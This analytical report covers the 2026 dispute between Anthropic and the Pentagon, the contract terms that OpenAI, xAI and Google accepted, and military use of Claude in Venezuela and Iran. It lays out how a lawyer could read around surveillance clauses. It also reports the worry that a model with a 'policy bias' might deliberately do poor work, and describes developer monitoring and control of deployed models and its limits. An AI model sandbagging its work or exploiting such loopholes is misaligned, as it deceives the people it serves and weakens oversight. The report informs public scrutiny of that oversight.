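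The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also relies on the word "appropriate", so the department may have seen the contract wording as its usual language. That did not help Anthropic, which wanted a limit independent of the department's policy.

### Bulk data on Americans

The disagreement over surveillance went deeper because Anthropic objected to some things that the law allows. Amodei worried about the records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations that agencies can buy without a warrant. A model can combine millions of these records, each of which may reveal little by itself, into a picture of a person's life. He argued that such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. In the emails, he had also raised a technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

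A promise to obey the law did not satisfy Anthropic because an agency's lawyers could approve uses that Anthropic wanted to ban. Under an "any lawful use" contract, an analyst who wanted the names and addresses of everyone at a protest would need only those lawyers to accept the purpose, perhaps a search for a foreign agent. A ban on analysing bulk data about Americans would bar the agency from using Claude for this even if the lawyers approved.

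Late in the talks, Anthropic made another concession. Mowshowitz reported that it was newly willing to allow Claude's use on material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), as long as it did not have to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. People briefed on the talks similarly said Anthropic would let the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, use Claude on classified FISA material, but wanted a legally binding promise that Claude would not be used on unclassified commercial data.

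FISA files include some Americans' messages, so the offer meant that Anthropic was willing to let Claude handle some private information about Americans. The company seems to have distinguished between data that agencies collect under a surveillance law and data they can simply buy.

The Pentagon also offered concessions, according to Mowshowitz. It was willing to drop most uses of "as appropriate" and accept terms that in effect ruled out some lawful uses, but it insisted on being able to analyse bulk data on Americans. In the leaked memo, Amodei said that near the end of the talks the Pentagon had proposed deleting a clause on the "bulk acquisition and analysis of data", according to the news site Coinlive.

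The evidence for these last exchanges is weaker than for the earlier ones. It comes from Amodei's memo and from anonymous sources, some of whom may have wanted to make Anthropic look reasonable. Still, the accounts agree that bulk data remained in dispute after the two sides had settled most of the other language. They also cast doubt on the claim that the Pentagon would accept no terms narrower than any lawful use.

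A defender of the Pentagon's position on the data could argue that a company should lobby for a new law and meanwhile let the government use the powers it has. Intelligence agencies already buy the data and may need it to find foreign spies. Congress can forbid the practice, and Amodei himself noted that members of both parties opposed it. But Anthropic's clause would not have stopped the Pentagon from buying data or analysing it with other software, though the results would probably have been worse for a while.

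### The orders of 27 February to 5 March

On Friday 27 February Michael was on a call with Anthropic executives about the bulk data, according to people briefed on the talks. He asked to speak to Amodei, who was not on the call, and the executives turned him down. At 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and called the company "RADICAL LEFT" and "WOKE". A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote that Anthropic wanted "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

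| Date | Action | What it ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump's post on Truth Social | All federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and similar users |
| 27 February | Hegseth's post on X | The Pentagon must designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and no military contractor, supplier or partner may do any business with it |
| 3 March | Hegseth's formal designation | The Pentagon excludes Anthropic from supplying its national security systems |
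| 5 March | Memo from the Pentagon's chief information officer | All parts of the department must remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and write the restriction into contracts |

Civilian agencies that had not been party to the argument over weapons began cutting off Anthropic's products at once. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its platform for federal staff, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to it. The Treasury announced on 2 March that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products.

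Hegseth's post went much further than his formal designation. Read literally, it barred a company selling boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' questions. The designation reached Anthropic on 4 March in two letters that cited different procurement laws. The next day, Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, so most customers were unaffected, and that Anthropic would challenge it in court.

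One of the two laws, passed after Congress took up the problem in 2010, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. According to the District Court, the government had never before applied that label to a domestic company.

Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the decision. He wrote that Anthropic had turned "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" into an unacceptable threat. In his view, the risk grew when the company insisted on terms stricter than the law and on an "approval role" in operations. He said it grew further when Anthropic used the talks for publicity, became "increasingly hostile" in the press and questioned the use of its technology during active operations. Michael also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change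 its behaviour during a war, an argument that government lawyers later largely abandoned.

Most of these reasons would justify looking for another supplier, since a company that argues publicly with its customer is hard to work with, but they are little evidence of sabotage. Michael gave a more plausible version of the worry on the *All In* podcast on Friday 6 March, Semafor reported. He feared that a model with a "policy bias" from Anthropic's constitution (the document that sets out Claude's values) might do poor work for Lockheed Martin on weapons, though he did not mind Boeing using it for commercial jets. A model could in principle give worse help with tasks that its training discourages. But Michael offered no example of Claude doing this, and the Pentagon could have tested for it.

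One of his own emails is also hard to reconcile with the memo. On the morning of 4 March, a day after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) reported that people on both sides said there was still a path to an agreement, and that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed they had been very close to one. The email is better evidence than these anonymous accounts, because Michael wrote it during the talks and had no obvious reason to exaggerate how close the two sides were. It suggests that he did not think Anthropic was likely to sabotage the military's systems, or at least thought the right contract could deal with the danger.

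Amodei's internal memo leaked the same day. Semafor, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the memo had infuriated the administration and led it to carry out the threatened designation. The memo probably did not prompt the decision, because Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March and The Information's article on the memo appeared on 4 March. The leak may have hardened the administration's position afterwards.

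On 5 March, Amodei apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views (Fortune, 2026). That day, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported that he had resumed talks with the department. The talks had produced no contract by 9 March, when Anthropic sued.

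## The terms that OpenAI, xAI, Google and others accepted in 2026

On 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth's deadline ran out, OpenAI accepted the standard that Anthropic had refused and agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. On 23 February, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) cited a source who said that the Pentagon had reopened talks with OpenAI with new urgency but that the two sides were "not close". According to Mowshowitz, they began negotiating this contract on 25 February, about two days before they reached agreement.

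Altman said OpenAI wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI companies. OpenAI asked the department to offer the same terms to every developer, including Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by Monday 2 March Altman regretted rushing the deal and told employees it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI added clauses on surveillance the same day.

The company has published extracts from the contract, but not the whole text, in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

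| Subject | Agreement of 27 February | Added on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | No change |
| Autonomous weapons | The model will not direct them "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | No change |
| Other high-stakes decisions | The model will not take those that need a human's approval "under the same authorities" | No change |
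| Surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" | No "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with "commercially acquired" data |
| Intelligence agencies | Nothing in the published clauses | The Pentagon "affirmed" that agencies such as the NSA will not use the service |

### The general permission and the sentence on weapons

The first sentence lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, provided the use is consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The Pentagon sets its own operational requirements, and the extracts do not name the protocols, so it is hard to find a limit beyond the law. OpenAI's public usage policy banned the use of weapons, but the sentence appears to release the Pentagon from that ban, because an army may lawfully use weapons.

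OpenAI describes one of its red lines as "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract is narrower, because it forbids this only where another rule requires human control. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which may not mean a human decision on each attack. If the navy wanted a model to choose which of several approaching boats to fire on, its lawyers could argue that the commander exercised enough judgment by switching the system on. If they were right, no rule would require human control of each shot, so the contract would not forbid the use. The contract's limit on other high-stakes decisions depends on other rules in the same way.

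The contract also repeats the directive's requirement for rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. This may add a little to existing rules, because OpenAI could still demand the testing under the contract if the Pentagon rewrote the directive.

OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the model. The agreement covers only models that run in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as the computer inside a drone, and OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on an edge device. No law imposes this restriction, and it would keep the model out of a missile that has to work without a radio link. But a weapon with a reliable connection could take its targets from a model in a data centre. Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic thought the cloud limit made no difference, because the models would run in the cloud anyway.

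### A search for people who visited a mosque

Brad Carson, a former general counsel and under secretary of the Army, tested the surveillance terms with a question an analyst might type: who went to the mosque in Tulsa and then booked a trip to New York? The analyst might, for example, give the model phone locations that the Pentagon bought from a data broker and ask it to find everyone who visited the mosque and then travelled.

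Under the Defense Intelligence Agency's reading of the law, the search needs no warrant and is probably legal, because the analyst is looking for a foreign armed group's courier rather than simply monitoring worshippers.

The surveillance paragraph of 27 February would not have stopped the search either. It requires the Pentagon to handle "private information" in line with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), Executive Order 12333 and other rules, including directives that require a "defined foreign intelligence purpose", which the analyst has. The paragraph forbids "unconstrained monitoring", but a single search for a courier is constrained. The Pentagon could also argue that data anyone can buy is not private. Axios concluded that the wording left location, browsing and financial records from data brokers "up for grabs".

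A final sentence forbids domestic law enforcement except as permitted by law, including the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which limits the use of troops as police. These terms restrict nothing that the law allows, but they still have some value to OpenAI because an illegal search would also breach the contract, and the company could then terminate it.

OpenAI may have misunderstood the law when it agreed to this. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security, told a questioner on X that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to collect or analyse commercial data at scale. She was wrong, at least in the government's view. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) cited a declassified 2022 report in which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence described such collection by the Pentagon and others. Senator Wyden told The Intercept that the Pentagon had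 bought and analysed Americans' location and browsing data for years.

### The additions of 2 March

After a weekend of criticism, Altman approached Emil Michael to rework the contract. The new text says that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". It adds that "the Department understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

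In ordinary English this forbids the mosque search, since the analyst would be using purchased data to pick out Americans by where they pray and travel. It therefore restricts more than existing law does. Carson agreed that, "if executed in good faith", the text introduced a new and needed limit. He then took the part of an "evil" Pentagon general counsel and, in a post that Mowshowitz reproduced, explained how he would get around it:

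- "Surveillance" has a technical meaning in FISA, which the clause cites. It means acquiring the contents of communications with a device, so analysing location records that the government has lawfully bought does not count.
- "Tracking" implies following a particular target over time. The analyst has named no target and asks only once.
- "Monitoring" also implies persistence, so a single search is not monitoring.

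His argument about surveillance seems the weakest of these. FISA defines "electronic surveillance", but the contract uses the broader term "surveillance". The clause also expressly mentions commercial data, and that mention would have no effect if using such data could never be surveillance, tracking or monitoring. Courts usually avoid reading a contract in a way that leaves some of its words without effect. The arguments about persistence are better, but a search that links a visit to Tulsa with a journey to New York reconstructs someone's movements, which many people would call tracking. If the analyst repeated the search every Friday, it would be hard to deny that this was monitoring.

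The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may leave a larger gap. An analyst may be looking for one foreign courier, but the results also include Americans who prayed at the same mosque, only because their phones are in the file. Intelligence agencies call this incidental collection and have long treated it as lawful. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI told The Intercept that the reference to intent was a "get out of jail free card". Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, passed on a law firm's informal view that intent is harder to prove than recklessness or negligence, neither of which the clause covers.

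Carson co-founded Public First, a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he has an interest in the matter. But his argument rests on published wording that anyone can check. He said only that the Pentagon might read the wording the way he described, and he thought that people in intelligence had mostly, though not always, justified the trust placed in them.

Officials would solve the problem by following the ordinary meaning of the clause in good faith. If they did not, OpenAI's safety stack might help. Mowshowitz thought a determined Pentagon lawyer could get around the new wording, but that it entitled OpenAI to build refusals around its own interpretation. With those refusals in place, the model would not give the analyst a list, whatever the lawyers had decided.

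This is a fair reply, but the wording still matters. According to Mowshowitz, the Pentagon and Anthropic both cared so much about contract language because they believed that, under an "all lawful use" contract, a developer could not legally build safeguards that refuse lawful requests unless another term excluded those requests. If they were right, the safety stack can block the mosque search only if the surveillance clause covers it. Mowshowitz added that their legal view might be mistaken.

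OpenAI said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement before using its services. Without one, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency could not run the search at all. An analyst on the intelligence staff of a combatant command, one of the headquarters that run military operations, might still be able to, because a command is not an intelligence agency.

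Carson doubted that the exclusion was in the contract, because it would keep OpenAI's models out of urgent intelligence work on the war with Iran. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, thought a real exclusion would appear in the contract and that only releasing the text could settle the question. Mulligan told one critic on X that she had no obligation to share contract language.

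The Pentagon's agreement to the additions is also puzzling, because days earlier its insistence on analysing bulk data on Americans had helped to end its talks with Anthropic. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new language proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". Perhaps the department objected to Anthropic more than to the limit, or could not risk losing a second supplier. It may also have read the clause as narrowly as Carson's imaginary lawyer did. The two sides had not formally signed the additions when Axios reported them on 3 March, but OpenAI's spokesperson said in September that the signed agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance.

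### Does the contract fix today's law in place?

OpenAI said that a later change in the law would not loosen the contract, because the contract "explicitly references the surveillance and autonomous weapons laws and policies as they exist today". This matters because the contract allows all lawful purposes, and the government can change some of these rules without Congress.

The published wording does not support the claim well. Only the weapons directive has a version date, 25 January 2023, which appears in the sentence on testing. The sentence on human control refers to whatever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires", with no date. If the Pentagon later dropped a requirement for human control, the natural reading is that the contractual limit would end too.

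The surveillance paragraph has no version dates. The "1978" in the reference to FISA is the year Congress passed the act, which it has amended many times since. If the contract meant only the 1978 text, it would exclude the 2008 amendments that created Section 702, and nobody seems to intend that. The clauses also refer to "applicable" laws and directives, which usually means those in force at the time of an action. The law firm that Howard consulted called applicable law "a moving target", and Mowshowitz reported that almost all the legal opinions he had seen rejected OpenAI's claim.

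The contract could have specified which version of the law applied by adding a few words, such as "as in force on 27 February 2026". An unpublished section may do this. OpenAI's case is strongest for the testing requirement. Mowshowitz also thought that requirement might stay fixed, though he considered it little barrier in practice.

### Is it stricter than Anthropic's contract?

OpenAI also wrote that its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". It cited the cloud limit, its control of the safety stack and the involvement of its own security-cleared engineers. It said other developers had weakened their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI also has a third red line, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems.

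Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published its full contract, so Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* rightly concluded that a thorough comparison was impossible. But most of the available evidence suggests that Anthropic's safeguards were stronger. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's 2025 contract had no "all lawful use" clause and expressly banned mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons without a human involved in the decision to strike. Claude Gov also had trained refusals, classifiers and Anthropic engineers who helped run it. Mowshowitz clearly sympathised with Anthropic and relied partly on private sources, but Michael, who did not sympathise with the company, complained of 25 pages of restrictions in the same contract.

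OpenAI may have been comparing its contract with an agreement it had never seen. It qualified its claim with "based on what we know", and Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI felt antitrust law prevented it from consulting Anthropic about terms. OpenAI's contract does seem stricter on where the model can run, and perhaps on who controls the safety stack. The February text was weaker on the two uses that caused the dispute. Anthropic's proposed ban on analysing bulk data about Americans would have covered the mosque file regardless of how "tracking" was defined.

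### The document on "minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 The Intercept published a contract document that seemed to contradict OpenAI's statement in February that it was not giving the Pentagon "guardrails off" models. The document, labelled P00003, was an expanded version of the July 2025 prototype contract. It listed among OpenAI's tasks testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The Pentagon had released the document in The Intercept's Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, along with a separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, in which OpenAI agreed to P00003.

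The Intercept received several explanations:

1. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed contract.
2. Hours later, after the outlet had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said that the Pentagon needed time to investigate.
3. Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to Michael, suggested that it might be a draft, promised a full explanation and then stopped replying.
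4. Days later the lawyer said that it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, with no definite date.

OpenAI's denial was firmer. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon had proposed the language in a draft, but OpenAI had rejected it and "never agreed" to such a term, and the signed agreement did not contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". The Pentagon's denial is weaker because it would still be true if the 6 February version had contained the phrase and the parties had removed it three weeks later.

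OpenAI's explanation is plausible. Negotiators exchange drafts with the same version number, and an office that handles information requests could easily pick the wrong file. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, none of those it received was marked as a draft, and the government's lawyer had at first confirmed this one. The final text would resolve the matter, but there is no sign that the Pentagon has since released the correct version of P00003. The contract of 27 February has a section with the same heading on mission models, but the government blacked out everything under it.

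Even if OpenAI did reject the phrase "minimal refusal", the document is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted. Heidy Khlaaf took the phrase to mean few or no safeguards. It could also mean something milder, such as a model that does not refuse to work with classified documents. Anthropic had already supplied such a model, Claude Gov. The document does not list the requests that the model should stop refusing.

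The February contract contained other terms that OpenAI had described only in outline. It allows OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. It also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received on xAI and Google, but it was still waiting for those companies' contracts for classified networks, so the absence does not show that they have less oversight.

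### xAI's agreement

xAI had accepted the Pentagon's standard before OpenAI did. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) identified it on 19 February as the company that had agreed to "all lawful use", while OpenAI and Google were undecided. By 23 February xAI had signed an agreement to put Grok on classified systems alongside Claude.

Neither xAI nor the Pentagon has published any clause of this agreement. From what is known, the mosque search needs only the approval of the Pentagon's lawyers. xAI's public rules would add little, since they contain no general ban on military use. The company also seemed more willing than its rivals to work on weapons. It was bidding in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software. OpenAI limited its part in the contest to turning voice commands into digital instructions and stayed out of drone control and target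 selection.

The agreement gave the Pentagon an alternative to Claude just before Hegseth's meeting with Amodei. But defence officials admitted to Axios that removing Claude would be very difficult, and it was unclear whether Grok could do all of Claude's work.

### Google's agreement

Google followed on 27 April, amending its existing contract to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. The Jerusalem Post reported that the contract allows use for "any lawful government purpose". The contract is classified, and most of what the public knows about it comes from a report in The Information that relied on an unnamed source.

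The contract mentions Google's limits. PYMNTS quoted a passage in which the parties agree that the Pentagon "should not" use the system for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The passage counts target selection as part of autonomous weapons. OpenAI's published clauses don't mention target selection, but "should not" is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's additions. It is also unclear whether the condition about human oversight applies only to weapons or also to surveillance. If it applies to both, Google has accepted mass surveillance of Americans with appropriate human oversight and control.

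These terms would do little to restrict the analyst at the combatant command. A search for visitors to one mosque may not count as "mass" surveillance, and the analyst's reading of the results could count as human oversight. If Gemini refused, the Pentagon could ask Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters, which Google has agreed to do at the government's request. Google's contract also gives it no right to veto lawful government decisions. OpenAI, by contrast, says that it has "full discretion" over its own safety settings and filters.

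Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised the deal as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). That seems a fair description of the quoted passage, although a court might give the passage some weight when interpreting the rest of the contract. A Google spokesperson replied that the company remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". The spokesperson repeated the contract's qualification but did not address Turner's point about enforcement.

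Google was still turning down some military projects. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. Google thus kept some control over what its engineers build for the military but gave up most of its say over how the military uses Gemini. Its managers told staff in a memo that the company "proudly" works with the armed forces, according to Fortune.

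### The eight companies of 1 May

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, a start-up that had not yet released a model. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7. Palantir had already offered Claude at Level 6. The Pentagon described the permitted use as "lawful operational use" and gave almost no other terms.

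The eight companies did not necessarily make the same concession. A model developer that accepts any lawful use gives up limits on its own product, while a cloud company may have little to give up. Amazon and Microsoft run other developers' models on their clouds, and Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker. Officials hoped the new deals would pressure Anthropic to drop its objections, according to a New York Times report that Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cited in a letter to Hegseth.

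### What senators asked

Six senators, led by Mark Warner, had tried to learn the terms before the May announcement. On 25 March they sent OpenAI, xAI, Amazon and other companies nine questions, with answers due by 3 April. In the letters, which the Office of Senator Warner (2026) released, they asked which models the Pentagon had received, whether anyone had trained or tested them for lethal autonomous warfare, and whether the contracts required human supervision of autonomous attacks.

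Some of the senators' questions were about practical gaps in the companies' assurances. OpenAI says its engineers with security clearances will watch for misuse, so the senators asked how those engineers could warn executives who have no clearance. They also asked whether a contract could prevent a company from telling Congress about unlawful use.

They asked for legally enforceable protections only against bulk surveillance of Americans "in violation of the law". A company could answer yes by pointing to a clause that repeats existing law, and its terms could still permit the mosque search. Warren's questions in her letter of 6 July were more relevant. She asked whether the Pentagon buys bulk commercial data, whether it uses AI to analyse data on Americans, and whether the contracts allow "incidental, non-targeted surveillance".

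Warren also requested the full contract language for all eight companies and an account of any differences. She asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of them terms that it had not offered Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February. She wrote that the department had given no details in response to earlier congressional requests, including her own of 23 March. She set a deadline of 20 July, but the Pentagon does not appear to have answered publicly.

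The type of contract makes the terms harder to find. According to the journalist Jack Poulson, the Pentagon made its frontier AI awards as "other transaction agreements". These agreements fall outside ordinary federal purchasing rules, so the government does not have to list them in its public spending database.

### The models enter service

ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026, after months of security testing. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that ChatGPT and Grok both had clearance for sensitive but unclassified information. OpenAI's published clauses concern its classified deployment, so they do not show which limits apply to ChatGPT Mil, the version on GenAI.mil.

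The change on classified systems was larger. Michael told reporters on 10 September that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to finish that month. Some months earlier, it had made the same switch in Palantir's Maven software, which grew out of the project that Google left in 2018. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He was defending his own decision and gave no test results.

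An official with access to GenAI.mil, speaking anonymously at the same conference, was less enthusiastic about the unclassified side. The official described paying for Claude at home and finishing in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official complained mainly about the platform, which did not allow building agents or connecting a model to an email inbox.

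## What a developer can see or stop once a military uses its model

The written terms of the Pentagon's 2026 agreements with OpenAI and Google still exclude some uses, but those limits only work if somebody can notice a breach and stop it. Most of the evidence on whether anyone can comes from the military's use of Claude, which was on the Pentagon's classified networks before its rivals.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

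US special operations forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, on 3 January 2026. Six weeks later The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters relayed the story in *US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) but could not immediately verify it. Straight Arrow News noted in *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* that it was unclear what Claude had done. It might have summarised intelligence weeks beforehand or helped to plan the assault.

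A senior administration official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had contacted a Palantir executive to ask whether the military had used Claude in the raid. The official thought the question implied disapproval, because "people were shot". Anthropic denied this, saying it had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon and that its talks with partners covered only routine technical matters.

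Emil Michael later said in a sworn declaration to the courts that an Anthropic executive had questioned a supplier about Claude's use in an operation. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government's record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the legality of the operation or something else. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

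If the official's account is right, Anthropic had to ask Palantir how its own model had been used, which suggests that Anthropic could not read the logs itself. Yet when the story broke, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fox News Digital, in an article carried by the radio station WFMD, that the company worked closely with partners "to ensure compliance" with its policies, though the partners presumably did most of the checking.

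### Target lists in Iran

The evidence that the military used Claude is stronger for Iran. The United States began its air campaign there on 28 February, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. Central Command, which was running the campaign, had used the model for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). Two more sources confirmed that Claude was used, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*, though the Pentagon had not said exactly what it was doing.

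"Target identification" could mean anything from labelling a photograph to choosing what to bomb. The Washington Post, as summarised by The Decoder, described a use closer to the second, in which Palantir's Maven software, with Claude embedded in it, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Maven then identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and proposes weapons and an angle of attack. An officer can select a target and a plan for striking it by clicking on a screen. With Claude added, commanders can ask for a list of missile batteries or senior officers, for example, and get a new list within minutes of a strike, once the damage reports are in.

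Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described Maven's functions at a Palantir conference on 12 March, and the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed that his staff were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". Neither official named Claude in the remarks that Klare quotes. So AI certainly helped to select targets, and Claude very likely took part, but outsiders don't know which steps Claude performed and which Maven's older image-recognition software did.

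It is also hard to tell whether this use complied with Anthropic's terms. The company's public policy rules out software for targeting, but the Pentagon had its own, looser terms, which nobody has published. Michael complained that those terms banned battlefield management, and ranking targets for a strike seems very similar. But Amodei said the use in Iran did not violate Anthropic's policies.

### The school in Minab

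On the first day of the campaign, a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. When Bloomberg asked Amodei in June whether Claude had played a role, he replied, "We don't know exactly how these models were used" (Manson and Chang, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*). He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen", but said he thought the military had obeyed Anthropic's principle that a human makes the final decision.

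The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) objected that if Amodei did not know how the military had used Claude, he could not know that a human had made the final decision. This seems right. Amodei may have been relying on the Pentagon's assurances or on how Maven normally works. Either could be a good reason to believe that an officer approved the strike, but neither lets Anthropic check whether one did.

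Klare considers AI's role in the strike unclear. He reports that Central Command, in a preliminary assessment, blamed intelligence maps that did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. He also says the site went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology.

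None of Anthropic's safeguards would have caught this kind of error, because nobody would have had to ask Claude for anything forbidden. If Claude did handle the site, it would have received a wrong map and returned a wrong answer, and the request would have looked like thousands of others.

Even the military may not be able to determine afterwards whether a strike relied on machine learning, and a developer can hardly audit records that its customer does not have. After a man died in a series of American strikes on Iraq and Syria in February 2024, a spokesperson told Airwars, a group that investigates civilian casualties, that the military could not tell whether specific strikes had used the technology.

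Anthropic's limit on weapons also depends on what the human does before approving a target. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, warned in Manson and Chang's article that approval could become a "rubber stamp". The military hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. That pace alone doesn't prove the reviews were careless, because many officers can work in parallel and some targets had probably been on file for years. But Jack Shanahan, who once ran Project Maven, also fears that officers will use the time AI saves them to make more decisions rather than better ones. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 rewrite of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, worries more about generals trusting their dashboards too much than about killer drones, according to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*.

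### Who can see the requests

What a developer can observe depends mainly on who runs the computers.

| Where the model runs | What the developer can observe | What it can stop after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own cloud service | Requests, answers and patterns across an account | Single requests or a whole account |
| A contractor's classified network (Claude Gov) | Nothing directly | Nothing |
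| A classified cloud with the developer's safety stack (OpenAI's description) | Whatever its classifiers and cleared staff can see | Requests that the safety stack blocks |
| A device in the field, without a connection | Nothing | Nothing |

On its own service, Anthropic runs safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. But once it delivers Claude Gov to the Pentagon or a contractor for use on a classified network, it cannot view the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The District Court found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" any access to Claude once it is part of a national security system. A monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything. The court called the usage policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce.

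Most of these facts come from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. The company had an obvious interest in making them public, because the Pentagon was accusing it of being able to sabotage Claude in wartime. But the government could have checked the claims against its own systems, and it produced no evidence against them. *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports that Anthropic also told a federal appeals court that it cannot control how the military uses its technology. These limits helped Anthropic answer the charge of sabotage, but they also meant that it could not tell whether the Pentagon was respecting its red lines.

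The finding also gives some support to OpenAI's claim that its agreement has better technical safeguards than Anthropic's. Mowshowitz had credited Claude Gov with classifiers, but a monitor that only records scores for someone else to read is weak. OpenAI says it runs its own safety stack and can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. If so, OpenAI can see much more than Anthropic could. OpenAI has not explained who reads a classifier's alert on a classified network, or how much of the request that person may see.

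A military's use of a model is hardest for the developer to monitor or stop when the model runs on a device in the field. A laptop in a command vehicle or a computer inside a drone may have no link to the developer, so only the model's training and the contract limit how the model is used.

### Refusals, classifiers and engineers

Trained refusals work wherever the model runs, including on an offline device. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that heard Anthropic's second case, wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. One example occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

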